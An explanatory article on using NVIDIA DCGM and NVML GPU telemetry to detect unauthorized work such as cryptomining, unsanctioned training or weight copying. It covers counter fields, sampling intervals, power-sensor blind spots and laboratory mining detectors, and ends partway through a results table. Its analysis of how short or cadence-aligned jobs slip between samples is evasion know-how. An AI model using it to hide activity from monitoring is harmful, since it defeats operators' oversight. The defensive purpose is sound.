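# GPU telemetry from NVIDIA's DCGM and NVML as a security signal

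## What NVML and DCGM report about a GPU

GPU telemetry consists of measurements that a graphics processing unit (GPU) and its driver produce, including how busy the GPU is, its power draw, its memory use and any faults. Operators of NVIDIA hardware read these measurements through two pieces of software. The NVIDIA Management Library (NVML) is a driver-level library that returns a GPU's current readings, and NVIDIA built its command-line tool, nvidia-smi, on it. Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) is a service that collects readings, runs health checks and keeps job statistics across servers. Both exist mainly for maintenance, but security teams are interested in them because the readings might expose someone who mines cryptocurrency on a company's GPUs, trains a model without permission, attacks GPU memory, or copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

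### Why operators collect readings

A GPU server is a computer with several GPUs, often eight. Its central processor loads data and starts programs, and the GPUs do the arithmetic for training a model or answering a prompt, mostly by multiplying large matrices. PCIe carries data between each GPU and the rest of the server, and NVLink, a faster NVIDIA connection, joins the GPUs to one another. A large training run spreads one calculation over thousands of GPUs that must exchange results at every step, so a single GPU that overheats or develops a memory fault can slow or stop all the others.

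NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* gives a purpose for each item that the company's fleet-monitoring agent collects. Clock speeds show whether heat or a power limit has slowed a GPU down. Operators use free memory to tell whether a larger job may fail to start and to decide where to place work. Lifetime counts of memory errors let them rank GPUs and decide which to retire first. Cost is another reason to collect readings, because an idle GPU is expensive equipment that earns nothing. NVIDIA cites security as a reason for collecting facts about the machine, such as its network addresses and the version of its container software, but the clock, memory and error readings are for maintenance. A security team that uses those readings has to work with other people's choices about what to record, how often, and for how long.

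### From sensor to alert

NVIDIA's *Core Services* gives an example power reading of 271.4 watts on GPU 0. A sensor on the GPU board measures the power draw, and the driver, the software that controls the chip, obtains the value. NVML then makes it available to other programs. One of these is nvidia-smi, a command that shows an administrator the current reading, which is lost unless someone saves the output.

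DCGM adds the ability to retain readings over time. NVIDIA's *Getting Started* describes its library as sitting on top of the driver and NVML. A background process called the host engine runs the library as a service. DCGM calls each kind of reading a field and gives it a number; board power is field 155. The host engine starts collecting a field when a client program sets up a watch, which specifies the GPUs, the fields, the collection interval and how long to keep the results. NVIDIA's *Fields and Watches* defines each resulting sample as six items: the type of device, the device's ID, the field number, the time of collection, the value, and a status showing whether the value is usable. The sample format has no item for a user, an account or a program.

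According to NVIDIA's *Learn*, a program that reads the field later normally gets the stored sample rather than triggering a new measurement, so the timestamp matters as much as the number. The store is in the server's main memory, discards old samples when it reaches its limits, and is lost when the host engine restarts.

DCGM Exporter makes readings available outside the server by publishing selected fields at a web address, in a format that Prometheus, a widely used monitoring database, can collect. According to NVIDIA, the Exporter runs its own host engine inside its own process by default, though an operator can point it at a separate one. It labels each value with details such as the GPU's unique identifier. On clusters that run Kubernetes, a system for scheduling containers, it can add the name of the container assigned to the GPU. The database fetches the page on a schedule and stores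 each value with its time and labels. *DCGM Metrics*, from the open-source cluster-building toolkit Omnia, describes a pipeline that uses VictoriaMetrics as the database and has a default interval of 10 seconds.

The last step is to set a rule for sending alerts. For example, an operator might have the database send a message whenever a GPU with no scheduled job draws more than 200 watts for ten minutes. DCGM can also raise some alerts without a database. NVIDIA's *Feature Overview* lists the conditions, which include uncorrectable memory errors, driver fault reports, and power or temperature above a set threshold. A client program has to register for these alerts, and register again after each notification.

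Values can go missing anywhere along this path. DCGM's command-line monitor prints "N/A" for a missing value. NVIDIA says the hardware may not support the field, permissions may be insufficient, the first sample may not have arrived yet, or the host engine may no longer be able to reach the GPU. Only the underlying status code shows which cause applies.

### The counters by family

NVIDIA has renamed many DCGM fields. The table uses the current names from NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers*. DCGM Exporter still publishes many readings under their older names, so existing dashboards and most published research use those. NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter Metrics* matches the older names to the new ones, but field numbers are a safer reference than names.

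| Reading | Current DCGM field (number) | Older name, if different | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU utilization | `DCGM_FI_DEV_GPU_UTIL_RATIO` (203) | `DCGM_FI_DEV_GPU_UTIL` | How much of the chip was working |
| Memory in use | `DCGM_FI_DEV_FB_USED` (252) | | What the memory holds |
| Power | `DCGM_FI_DEV_BOARD_POWER_WATTS` (155) | `DCGM_FI_DEV_POWER_USAGE` | Which program drew it |
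| Temperature | `DCGM_FI_DEV_GPU_TEMP_CELSIUS` (150) | `DCGM_FI_DEV_GPU_TEMP` | Whether work or poor cooling caused it |
| Clock speed | `DCGM_FI_DEV_SM_CLOCK` (100) | | Whether the cycles did any work |
| PCIe data sent by the GPU | `DCGM_FI_PROF_PCIE_TX_BYTES` (1009) | | Content and final destination |
| NVLink traffic | `DCGM_FI_DEV_NVLINK_THROUGHPUT_TOTAL` (449) | `DCGM_FI_DEV_NVLINK_BANDWIDTH_TOTAL` | Content |
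| Repaired memory errors | `DCGM_FI_DEV_ECC_SBE_VOL_TOTAL` (310) | | Whose data the error hit |
| Uncorrectable memory errors | `DCGM_FI_DEV_ECC_DBE_VOL_TOTAL` (311) | | Whether wear or an attack caused them |
| Driver fault reports | `DCGM_FI_DEV_XID_ERROR` (230) | `DCGM_FI_DEV_XID_ERRORS` | The person whose program was running |
| Process accounting | `DCGM_FI_DEV_PROCESS_ACCOUNTING_STATS` (205) | `DCGM_FI_DEV_ACCOUNTING_DATA` | The person behind the process |
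| Multiprocessor activity | `DCGM_FI_PROF_SM_UTIL_RATIO` (1002) | `DCGM_FI_PROF_SM_ACTIVE` | Whether threads computed or waited |
| Tensor-core activity | `DCGM_FI_PROF_TENSOR_UTIL_RATIO` (1004) | `DCGM_FI_PROF_PIPE_TENSOR_ACTIVE` | The purpose of the arithmetic |
| Memory-interface activity | `DCGM_FI_PROF_DRAM_UTIL_RATIO` (1005) | `DCGM_FI_PROF_DRAM_ACTIVE` | Which addresses a program read |

Memory in use counts the megabytes that programs have allocated, whether or not they are using them. Software that serves a language model often allocates most of the GPU's memory when it starts and holds it while waiting for requests, so it is normal for an otherwise idle GPU to have nearly full memory.

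Power, temperature and clock speed tend to move together. Work raises power draw, temperature follows with a delay that depends on the cooling, and the GPU lowers its clocks if either passes a limit. DCGM also reports the total energy used since the driver last loaded, in millijoules (field 156). The difference between two readings of that total is the energy used between them, including any burst between two power samples.

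The traffic fields measure volume. NVIDIA defines PCIe direction from the GPU's side, so "transmit" means data leaving the GPU for the rest of the server, and "receive" means data arriving. The transmit field is therefore the relevant one for detecting model weights leaving the GPU. PCIe byte counts include packet headers as well as data. NVIDIA's documentation is inconsistent about NVLink. The current field catalogue says the byte counts include headers, while the *Feature Overview* says they exclude them. This discrepancy matters when an investigator tries to match traffic to the exact size of a model file.

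Error-correcting code (ECC) stores check bits alongside the data so that the GPU can correct single-bit errors and detect most double-bit errors, which are uncorrectable. DCGM counts the two types separately. "Volatile" counts cover the period since the last reset, and "aggregate" counts persist over the life of the board. Other fields break down the totals by location, such as main GPU memory, caches or registers. DCGM also counts the faulty memory rows that the GPU has replaced with spares.

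An Xid error is a fault report that the NVIDIA driver writes to the system log, with a number that identifies the type of fault. One number means that a memory page is awaiting retirement, and another means that the GPU has "fallen off the bus", or stopped responding over PCIe. Some Xid errors are caused by faulty hardware and others by bugs in a user's program. The DCGM field for Xid errors contains the fault number, not a count of errors. According to NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter Release Notes*, the Exporter added cumulative counts for each Xid number in July 2026. These counts are off by default and reset to zero whenever the Exporter restarts.

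The remaining family comes closest to identifying who or what is using a GPU. NVML can list the processes running on a GPU and the memory each one holds, and nvidia-smi prints that list. DCGM once had fields for lists of process IDs, but NVIDIA removed them in version 3.0, according to its *DCGM Release Notes*. DCGM still offers accounting statistics for processes if the host engine runs with full administrator rights or someone enabled accounting beforehand. The Exporter gained per-process readings in May 2026. The operating system assigns process IDs and later reuses them, so connecting one to a job or a person requires other records.

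### How 100 percent utilization can mean a nearly idle chip

Most dashboards show GPU utilization first, and it is easy to misread. It is the share of a short window in which at least one program was running on the GPU, regardless of how much of the chip that program used. The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference*, written for a monitoring dashboard, adds that utilization can stay high while a program stalls or waits for other processors to catch up.

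A data-center GPU contains many streaming multiprocessors (SMs) that can work independently. NVIDIA's A100 has 108. A programmer divides a GPU program into blocks, and the GPU assigns each block to one SM. If a program with a single block runs without pause on an A100, GPU utilization reads 100 percent even though 107 SMs are idle.

SM activity corrects this. It measures the fraction of time in which an SM had at least one group of threads assigned to it, averaged over all the SMs on the chip. If a program occupies *b* of the chip's *N* SMs for a fraction *t* of the interval, then, in a simplified picture of the hardware,

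SM activity = (*b* / *N*) × *t*

while GPU utilization over the same interval is just *t*. The single-block program scores 1/108, or about 0.9 percent. NVIDIA gives two further cases. A program that fills a fifth of the SMs for the whole interval has an SM activity of 20 percent, and so does a program that fills every SM for a fifth of the interval. GPU utilization separates them, at 100 percent for the first and 20 percent for the second. The two readings are more informative side by side than either is alone.

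SM activity can overstate how much computing a GPU is doing, because threads waiting for data from memory count as active. NVIDIA treats a value of at least 80 percent as necessary but not sufficient for effective use of the GPU, and a value below 50 percent as a likely sign of waste.

Tensor-core activity is the more specific reading for AI work. Tensor cores are the circuits inside each SM that multiply small matrices, and they do most of the arithmetic in modern models. In one NVIDIA demonstration, a test program ran half-precision matrix multiplications on an A100. The general compute engine was active about 97 percent of the time and the tensor cores about 93 percent. Memory-interface activity was 0.000, presumably because the program reused the same small matrices and hardly touched main GPU memory. A program with the same engine activity but no tensor activity would be doing another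 kind of calculation. But high tensor activity does not show that a GPU is training a model, since this test program only generated load.

These finer readings are profiling counters, hardware counts of activity inside the GPU that DCGM averages over an interval. They are harder to get than utilization. On Linux, they have required administrator privileges since driver version 418.43. Some GPUs also cannot measure every combination of counters at once. The older V100, for example, cannot measure SM activity and tensor activity together, so DCGM samples them in rotation. The configuration that NVIDIA ships with DCGM Exporter enables tensor-core and memory-interface activity, but not SM activity or ECC error totals. An operator who keeps this configuration will have no record of SM activity with which to spot the single-block program.

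### What no counter contains

DCGM has hundreds of fields, and its readings of GPU activity are ratios, byte counts, watts, degrees, error totals and device states. None contains the program's code or the data it processed. The memory readings give amounts and rates, so they cannot show which addresses a program read. A process list may include the name of the executable, which for AI work is often just "python", but it does not name the files the program opened. The readings also cannot show intent, because the same training job produces similar readings whether or not the engineer had approval to run it.

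Security teams use this data to ask whether unexpected work is running on the GPUs, whether someone is reading out a model's weights, and who is doing it. Utilization, power, and SM and tensor-core activity are directly relevant to detecting unexpected work, as long as the team knows what expected work looks like on its own machines. Memory and PCIe traffic are the relevant readings for detecting someone reading out the weights, but heavy memory traffic is normal because a GPU reads weights from its memory every time the model produces an answer. The six items in a DCGM sample do not include a user's name, so the team has to identify the user from the scheduler, the operating system and the login records.

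## How often the counters are read and what they miss

A ten-second job on an otherwise idle GPU raises its utilization, power draw and SM activity, but the monitoring database may not record any of this. Whether the job shows up depends on four intervals: how often the sensor updates, how long a period each value is averaged over, how often DCGM takes a sample, and how often the database collects one. "Sampling rate" can refer to any of them.

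### From the sensor to the database

A program that reads a sensor again before the sensor updates gets the old value. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) found that the power reading updates about every 20 milliseconds on the V100 and every 100 milliseconds on the newer A100 and H100.

The averaging window is the period that one value summarizes. For GPU utilization, NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) gives a window of one sixth of a second to one second, depending on the product. A reading of 40 percent therefore means that programs were running for 40 percent of that window, and it doesn't measure activity in the half minute before.

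NVIDIA documents a default of one sample per second for DCGM's profiling counters, with a minimum interval of 100 milliseconds. DCGM Exporter collects a sample every 30 seconds by default, according to NVIDIA's *Install DCGM Exporter*, but operators can set a shorter interval for individual fields. NVIDIA's example collects temperature and power every five seconds.

Finally, the database fetches the Exporter's page. Convox's *dcgm scrape interval*, documentation for a cloud deployment platform, gives a default of 15 seconds and a maximum of five minutes. Because a fetch returns only the latest stored sample, a database that fetches every 15 seconds from an Exporter with the 30-second default stores each sample twice, and a value can be almost 30 seconds old when it arrives. An analyst who sees two high utilization readings 15 seconds apart might conclude that the GPU was busy throughout,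 when both came from a single window of one second or less. Netdata's *Nvidia Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM)*, documentation for a monitoring product, advises setting the two intervals to the same value.

### A power reading that covers a quarter of the run time

Power is an attractive signal for a security team because any heavy computation needs it. But researchers long used NVIDIA's power readings without knowing what period each reading covered. Yang and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies that relied on these readings. In five, the researchers gave no details of their measurement method, and in the other two they assumed that nvidia-smi sampled power evenly.

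Yang and colleagues tested more than 70 GPUs of over 25 models, including ten A100s and ten H100s. The models ranged from the first NVIDIA generation with power management to Hopper, the H100's generation. Their test program alternated between heavy arithmetic and sleep, so that power draw rose and fell in a square wave. They could set the length of each phase and the number of SMs used. For about 20 cards they had physical access to, they also placed a meter between the power supply and the GPU and recorded the actual draw 5,000 times a second.

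The first of three experiments measured the update interval by switching the load rapidly and timing how long each reading stayed the same. The second measured how quickly a reading followed a change by raising the load once and holding it for six seconds. On some settings the reading jumped at the next update, and on others it climbed steadily over a full second, as a one-second average would.

The third experiment measured the averaging window. The researchers made one cycle of the load last exactly one update interval, so a reading that averaged the whole interval would always cover one complete cycle and stay level, halfway between high and low. Readings on the RTX 3090, a gaming card, stayed level. Readings on the A100 swung up and down, so they had to be averaging only part of the interval. The researchers then calculated the readings that windows of different lengths would have produced,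 and a window of 25 milliseconds out of every 100 best matched the A100's readings.

An A100's power reading covers only 25 of every 100 milliseconds, so even large changes in power during the other 75 don't affect it. If a load is high for 50 milliseconds and low for the next 50, its true average is the midpoint, but the 25-millisecond window has a one-in-four chance of falling entirely in the high phase and the same chance of falling entirely in the low phase. If the load repeats exactly every 100 milliseconds, the window lands at the same point in every cycle and the reading repeats the same error. Users cannot correct this by shifting the window, because the measurement cycle starts when the machine boots.

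On the H100, the 25-millisecond window applies to the "instant" power reading, which NVIDIA added to nvidia-smi as an option in 2023. The default reading on that card is a one-second average. Yang and colleagues describe it as a running average of the instant reading. If so, the default is smoother but still leaves out three-quarters of the run time.

The gaps produced large errors in estimates of energy use. The researchers ran nine ordinary programs, including image classification and signal processing, and compared the energy calculated from nvidia-smi with the energy measured by the external meter. When they ran each program once and did not correct the readings, the average error was 39 percent, and some errors reached 70 percent. They cut the average to about 5 percent by repeating each program many times, discarding the first readings, and inserting short delays so that the window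 fell on different parts of the work. A security team cannot use this method because it does not control the program it is measuring.

The remaining 5 percent error came from the electrical components that measure current. NVIDIA's documentation listed accuracy within 5 watts, but the error grew in proportion to the power draw, so at an H100's 700 watts, a 5 percent error is 35 watts. The error was consistent on any one card but varied between cards, even of the same model. A team can therefore compare a GPU's power readings with its own history more safely than with another GPU's readings.

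These results are from 2023 and reflect the drivers of that time. Yang and colleagues also found that the instant reading on the GH200, which combines a Hopper GPU with a central processor, included the processor's power and covered only 20 of every 100 milliseconds of GPU activity. *PowerSensor3* (2025) still reports that NVIDIA GPUs update their power readings about ten times a second. For Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, the nearest measurements are NVIDIA's own. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) tested the GB200 in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, but they studied clock speed and tensor-core activity rather than the power sensor. The 25 percent figure would therefore need a new test before it could be applied to Blackwell.

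### Why faster polling does not help

Polling more often helps catch missed events only until the polling interval matches the sensor's update interval. In *Maximum Sampling Rate of GPU Power Measurement using NVML*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user described reading the power of an old K40m GPU in a loop and getting 274,394 values in 100 seconds. The user suspected that most were repeats, which is consistent with earlier researchers' finding that sensors of that generation update every 15 milliseconds. At that rate, the sensor would have produced about 6,700 new values in 100 seconds, and the loop would have read each one about 41 times on average.

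Averaging also limits what the readings show, because a power reading averaged over one second still covers a full second even when it is read every 50 milliseconds. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) describes polling NVIDIA power readings at that rate and treats the results only as smoothed diagnostics, which could not separate short bursts of text generation from the gaps between them. AMD hardware has the same problem. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) draws the same distinction between how often a sensor produces data and how often a tool detects the change, and reports that averaging could make a sudden jump from idle to full power appear to take several seconds.

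Reading DCGM's profiling counters at short intervals can produce false values. NVIDIA warns that when DCGM has to sample counters in rotation, collecting them at high frequency returns zeroes, which an analyst could mistake for an idle GPU. DCGM also has to pause these counters while an engineer uses some of NVIDIA's other performance tools, and it publishes blank values during the pause.

### The chance of seeing a short job

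Suppose each utilization reading covers the preceding second and the database gets a new reading every 30 seconds. A 10-second job that starts at a random moment then has about a 63 percent chance of not appearing in any reading. A reading includes some of the job only if it is collected between the job's start and one second after its end, a span of 11 seconds. Collections are 30 seconds apart, so the chance that one falls within that span is 11/30, or about 37 percent.

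For a job of length *L*, an averaging window *w* and a polling interval *T*,

chance of appearing = (*L* + *w*) / *T*, up to a maximum of 100 percent.

The polling interval dominates the result:

| Polling interval | 10-second job | 60-second job |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100% | 100% |
| 15 seconds | 73% | 100% |
| 30 seconds | 37% | 100% |
| 60 seconds | 18% | 100% |
| 100 seconds | 11% | 61% |
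| 5 minutes | 4% | 20% |

The longer intervals are realistic. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) reports that two large earlier studies of GPU clusters, Philly and Helios, collected utilization every 100 seconds.

Even if the job appears in the data, it may still go undetected. The chance that it fills the whole one-second window is only 9/30, or 30 percent. In another 7 percent of cases, the window includes only the beginning or end of the job, so the reading is lower. At best, the database then contains one high reading between two low ones, which would not trigger an alert that requires ten minutes of high activity. A single high reading would also not be unusual on a shared cluster. About a quarter of the 7,399 jobs that Sheinberg and colleagues studied at Princeton University lasted less than ten minutes.

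A job is more likely to appear in the data if it is repeated. If someone runs the same 10-second job ten times at random, unrelated moments, the chance that at least one run appears is 1 − (19/30)^10, or about 99 percent. But the one-second window leaves 29 seconds of each cycle unobserved, and a job that repeats in step with the collections could fall in that gap every time. Varying the collection times slightly would break that pattern, though it would not raise the chance of catching any single run.

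### What a running total records

A cumulative counter, such as DCGM's energy total, depends much less on when it is read. Suppose an idle GPU draws 100 watts and a job raises this to 600 watts for 10 seconds. Over a 30-second polling interval, the GPU uses 8,000 joules instead of the 3,000 it would have used idle. The total includes the extra 5,000 joules even if every momentary power reading missed the job. If the database skips a collection, the difference between the next reading and the last stored one still includes them.

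The total doesn't show how much power a job drew or for how long. Dividing 8,000 joules by 30 seconds gives an average of 267 watts, but a job that drew a steady 267 watts for the whole interval would produce the same figure, as would one that added 250 watts for 20 seconds. The operator also can't tell when within those 30 seconds the energy was used. There is a one-in-three chance that a reading falls during the 10-second job, which splits the extra energy between two intervals and makes each increase smaller.

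*Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* uses the energy total as its main measure for this reason, with a reading at the start and end of each test. However, the total is only as accurate as the measurements the hardware adds up. Yang and colleagues tested the power readings but not the energy total, so their work does not show whether the total also omits part of the run time.

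Each value from DCGM's profiling counters is an average since the last sample, rather than a momentary reading or a running total. A gigabyte sent over PCIe in one second produces the same average rate whether it moved steadily or in bursts, so a copy of model weights would add to the interval's traffic without showing exactly when it happened. According to Pedersen and colleagues, DCGM's tensor-activity counter averages over at most 30 seconds, and they advise operators to collect it at least every 30 seconds.

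DCGM reports clock speed at the instant of the reading, so one reading could be well above or below the average. During a single uninterrupted matrix multiplication on an H100, Pedersen and colleagues saw the clock move between about 1,200 and 1,560 megahertz as the GPU managed its power and temperature.

Longer sampling intervals hardly affect average measurements of long jobs. Pedersen and colleagues ran matrix multiplications on a GB200 for 3,000 seconds and used tensor activity and clock speed to calculate how much of the GPU's arithmetic capacity was in use. They compared one-second sampling with longer intervals. Even at 30 seconds, the average was within about 0.2 percentage points of the one-second result of around 55 percent, because the errors largely canceled out over 100 samples. A 30-second interval can measure an hour of steady training very accurately, even though it misses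 most ten-second jobs.

### Profiling counters without DCGM

Since 2022, NVML has had its own interface for profiling data, called GPM. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) tested it at RWTH Aachen University in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*. GPM works on Hopper and later GPUs and needs no software beyond the driver's library. A monitoring program records the state of the counters, waits, records it again, and uses NVML to compute averages over that interval. These include SM activity, tensor-core activity, and PCIe and NVLink traffic.

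Because the hardware counts continuously, a burst between two readings still contributes to the average. The readings must be at least 100 milliseconds apart, as in DCGM, and NVML returns only the averages, not the raw counts. Wassermann and colleagues observed no interference with DCGM or with NVIDIA's performance tools, but they did not report how much processing time the collection itself uses.

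They then collected readings once a minute for four weeks from 52 servers, each with four H100s, and compared utilization with average power, which they calculated from the energy total. The nvidia-smi utilization reading had a correlation of 0.79 with power, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. GPM's version of GPU utilization reached 0.86, and its SM utilization, which corresponds to DCGM's SM activity, reached 0.95. The SM reading tracks power much more closely, so it is better suited to a security team checking whether power and activity agree.

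GPM's SM utilization can also overstate how long a GPU was busy. Wassermann and colleagues noticed that it sometimes exceeded GPU utilization, which should be impossible, since no SM can be active when no program is running. This happens because GPM measures SM activity as a share of clock cycles, while GPU utilization is a share of time. A GPU slows its clock when idle, so an idle second contains fewer cycles than a busy one. For example, if every SM is busy for half of an interval at 1,980 megahertz, and the GPU idles at 345 megahertz for the other half, the busy half contains 1,980 / (1,980 + 345), or 85 percent, of the cycles. SM utilization then reads 85 percent, although the GPU was busy for only half the time.

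The researchers' correction estimates how busy the SMs were while programs were running:

corrected SM utilization = (average clock × raw SM utilization) / (clock while programs run × share of time programs run)

In the example, the average clock is 1,162.5 megahertz, and the formula correctly gives 100 percent because every SM was busy during the working half. On three test applications, the raw SM utilization differed from a detailed NVIDIA profiler's results by 28 percentage points on average, and the corrected figure differed by about 2. The correction needs clock readings from the same period, but each reading captures only a single moment. With one reading a minute, Wassermann and colleagues considered the data good enough for two-hour jobs that were idle for no more than a fifth of the time, but they make no such claim for short jobs.

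Wassermann and colleagues found that nvidia-smi prints GPM readings one interval late. In their test, which took readings every 90 seconds, a program ran from 17:18:12 to 17:18:58. Its PCIe traffic should have appeared in the line for 17:19:36 but appeared in the line for 17:21:07. An investigator who matched that line to login records would check the wrong 90 seconds.

### The cost and value of finer sampling

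Slow polling is largely a choice. In the Princeton study, Sheinberg and colleagues wrote a small program that read DCGM every 100 milliseconds on 319 A100s. On a server with four GPUs, each round of readings took about 0.8 milliseconds, and saving the results took another 60 milliseconds once a minute. Together, these steps used about 0.9 percent of one processor core and had a negligible effect on the GPUs. Storage was the larger burden, at about 1.5 gigabytes per server per day, or roughly 130 gigabytes a day for the cluster's 89 servers.

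The finer data showed patterns that slower sampling hid. One job, which the researchers thought was probably AI training, used 16 GPUs for 12 hours and repeated a seven-second cycle almost without variation. In each cycle, the GPUs sat idle for about one second, apparently while they waited to synchronize, and network traffic reached its limit for about two seconds. A 30-second average covers more than four of these cycles, so it stays nearly constant. The cycle could help a security team distinguish distributed training from other heavy work, but only if the team samples often enough to see it. One detector that researchers have built to find hidden AI training needs one-second samples, which means 30 times as many readings as the Exporter takes by default.

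Even a reading every 100 milliseconds is slow compared with individual GPU programs, which often run for a few milliseconds or less. Sheinberg and colleagues say they would have sampled faster if DCGM had allowed it. Ten readings a second can represent a pattern that repeats up to five times a second. Anything faster either averages away or shows up as a slower pattern that does not exist. Ji, Pan and Xu (2026), in *Bit2Watt*, found that the routine monitoring of cloud platforms and data-center facilities captures high-frequency changes in GPU power only weakly. Whether an operator can detect these changes depends on where power is measured and at what time resolution, so a flat line on a facility's power dashboard is poor evidence that the GPUs' power draw was steady.

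## Recognizing cryptomining in laboratory tests

Slow polling is less of a problem for detecting cryptomining than for detecting most other activity, because a miner must run for hours to earn much and does nearly the same thing the whole time. Cryptojacking is mining on someone else's computers without permission, which leaves the owner paying for the hardware and electricity. Several research groups have tested whether ordinary GPU readings can reveal it, and some report high detection rates. Few of those tests used data-center GPUs, and the evidence is weakest for GPUs that are already running other work.

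### Why mining leaves a pattern

Many cryptocurrencies rely on proof of work, in which computers compete to solve a puzzle and the winner adds the next batch of transactions and collects a reward. A miner combines the batch's data with a trial number and puts the result through a hash function, which turns any input into a short, unpredictable output. The miner repeats this with new numbers until an output falls below a set target or another miner wins. Failed attempts don't help the miner choose the next number, so its expected income depends only on how many attempts it makes per second, its hash rate.

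A GPU mining cryptocurrency runs the same short program on thousands of trial numbers at once, without pause, so its utilization stays high and its power draw is steady. PCIe traffic is low because the GPU generates the trial numbers itself, and the host only sends a brief description of each new batch and collects an occasional result. Clock speed also tends to settle, though a GPU near its power limit may keep adjusting it, as Pedersen and colleagues saw on an H100.

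*MagTracer* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a magnetic sensor costing about $3 to measure how regular a GPU's work is. The sensor, placed on the outside of a computer case, sampled the magnetic field from the GPU's power cables 38,400 times a second. When a GTX 1080 Ti gaming card was mining, the signal had a sharp peak at about 1,500 Hz. The peak was absent when the card trained a neural network, rendered graphics, decrypted video or simulated physics.

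They explain the peak by the way a GPU hands out work. It starts as many threads as its registers can hold, each thread computes one hash, and then the GPU starts the next group. The rate of repetition is

repetitions per second = hash rate / threads running at once

The GTX 1080 Ti has 28 SMs with about 65,500 registers each. If each mining thread needs 80 registers, about 22,400 threads fit on the card. At 33 million hashes per second, the cycle repeats about 1,473 times a second.

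DCGM's fastest readings are 100 milliseconds apart, so each one would average about 147 of these cycles. NVML and DCGM therefore show only a level line, not the rhythm that the magnetic sensor detected. It hardly matters which part of each 100 milliseconds NVIDIA's power sensor measures, because even the 25-millisecond window that Yang and colleagues found on the A100 would cover about 37 cycles.

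### Algorithms limited by memory or by arithmetic

The power level and memory traffic depend on the mining algorithm. Ethereum used Ethash until it abandoned mining in 2022, and some smaller currencies still use it. For each attempt, Ethash performs two hash calculations and 64 look-ups at random places in a large table. The look-ups take most of the time because the designers wanted to limit the advantage of specialized mining chips over GPUs. When Xiao and colleagues removed either the hash calculations or the look-ups from the program, the magnetic peak disappeared.

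Bitcoin's algorithm needs almost no memory, so its hash rate depends on the speed of arithmetic. Other algorithms depend on the speed of both arithmetic and memory. KawPow adds more arithmetic to the memory look-ups, and the GTX 1080 Ti computes 21.5 million KawPow hashes a second, compared with 32 million for Ethash.

A GPU running a memory-limited miner should have a busy memory interface and high SM activity, even though its threads spend much of their time waiting for data. An arithmetic-limited miner should have similar SM activity, an almost idle memory interface, and higher power draw. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (Benda, Kurshan and Franzon, 2026) reports a power gap of this kind between two programs that were not miners. On an NVIDIA L40S, continuous matrix multiplication drew 349 watts and repeated memory reads drew 237 watts, both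 at about 100 percent utilization.

Therefore, no single power level identifies mining. But the algorithms all hash mainly with integer and bitwise operations rather than matrix multiplication, so the tensor cores should be idle.

### A decision tree built on nvidia-smi readings

Conventional malware monitoring can miss GPU mining. In *Overcoming the Pitfalls of HPC-based Cryptojacking Detection in Presence of GPUs*, Pott, Gulmezoglu and Eisenbarth (2023) detected mining on a CPU with 96 percent accuracy from its performance counters, but the method failed when the mining moved to the GPU. After they added GPU readings, the detection rate was 99.86 percent.

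Their GPU readings were fan speed, temperature, power, memory utilization and GPU utilization. Tanana (2024), in *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking*, objected that fan speed and temperature largely duplicate each other, and that temperature also depends on the room, the GPU model and the cooling. Tanana instead looked for a few simple differences between miners and other programs, using a Windows 11 desktop with a 12-gigabyte RTX 3060 gaming card. The miners were three configurations of XMRig, a mining program popular with cryptojackers. The legitimate programs were the 3D design software Blender, the game Elden Ring, and FurMark, which tests a graphics card under maximum load.

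Tanana compared the programs on four measures, three of them from nvidia-smi:

1. **GPU load:** The miners averaged about 92 percent and never fell below 85 percent. Some legitimate programs also had a high load, so this measure was not enough on its own.
2. **Variation in load:** The miners' load had a standard deviation below 3.1. For legitimate programs it was at least 4.7, except for FurMark, which was as steady as a miner.
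3. **GPU memory:** Each miner filled at least 96 percent of the card's memory. The legitimate programs averaged less than 79 percent, which distinguished FurMark from the miners.
4. **Main memory:** The miners used between 3.1 and 4.2 gigabytes of the computer's own memory, and the amount hardly changed. Other programs' use usually varied.

Tanana used these differences to build a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no tests. When a process matches the miners' profile, the program reports the process ID to the user, who decides whether to stop the process.

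The tree identified all three miners and raised no false alarms on the three legitimate programs, but Tanana had used those same programs to design it. A more informative test used ten more XMRig configurations and five more legitimate programs. The tree detected eight of the ten configurations and wrongly flagged one legitimate program, the PassMark benchmark. The two configurations it missed did not run at a steady full load.

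Those samples are too small to give precise rates. With eight detections out of ten, the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 44 to 97 percent. With one false alarm out of five, the interval for the false-positive rate runs from below 1 percent to about 72 percent.

Tanana also did not test live malware. Researchers normally run malware inside a virtual machine to contain it, but the GPU performed too poorly in one for this experiment. Tanana instead ran ordinary mining software with configurations published on cybersecurity websites. The results therefore apply to mining itself, but malware might behave differently to avoid detection.

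The memory threshold is unlikely to work in a data center. Xiao and colleagues estimate that a typical GPU mining algorithm needs about 4 gigabytes, which is 5 percent of an 80-gigabyte GPU. A 96 percent threshold could miss the miner and make a language-model server look suspicious, because such a server normally holds most of the GPU's memory. None of the eight legitimate programs was an AI training job or a scientific simulation. Tanana also left open whether the method could find a miner running alongside one.

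### Five-minute recordings from an L40S

Benda and colleagues propose a separate security chip, stacked with an AI processor, that would watch for abnormal activity. Their experiment used NVML in place of the chip to read 20 measurements ten times a second, including power, temperature, utilization, clock speeds, PCIe traffic and memory-error counts. They recorded six conditions on L40S data-center GPUs in a university cluster, and the recordings they describe in detail lasted five minutes each.

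| Condition | What the GPU was doing | Reported utilization | Average power | SM clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | No user program | 0% | 44.6 W | 0–1,755 MHz |
| Training | Continuous matrix multiplication | 99.7% | 348.9 W | 1,478 MHz |
| Inference | Small neural network with 40-millisecond pauses | 0% | Below 90 W | 2,520 MHz |
| Stand-in miner | Matrix multiplication, scheduled differently | 0% | 87.2 W | 2,422 MHz |
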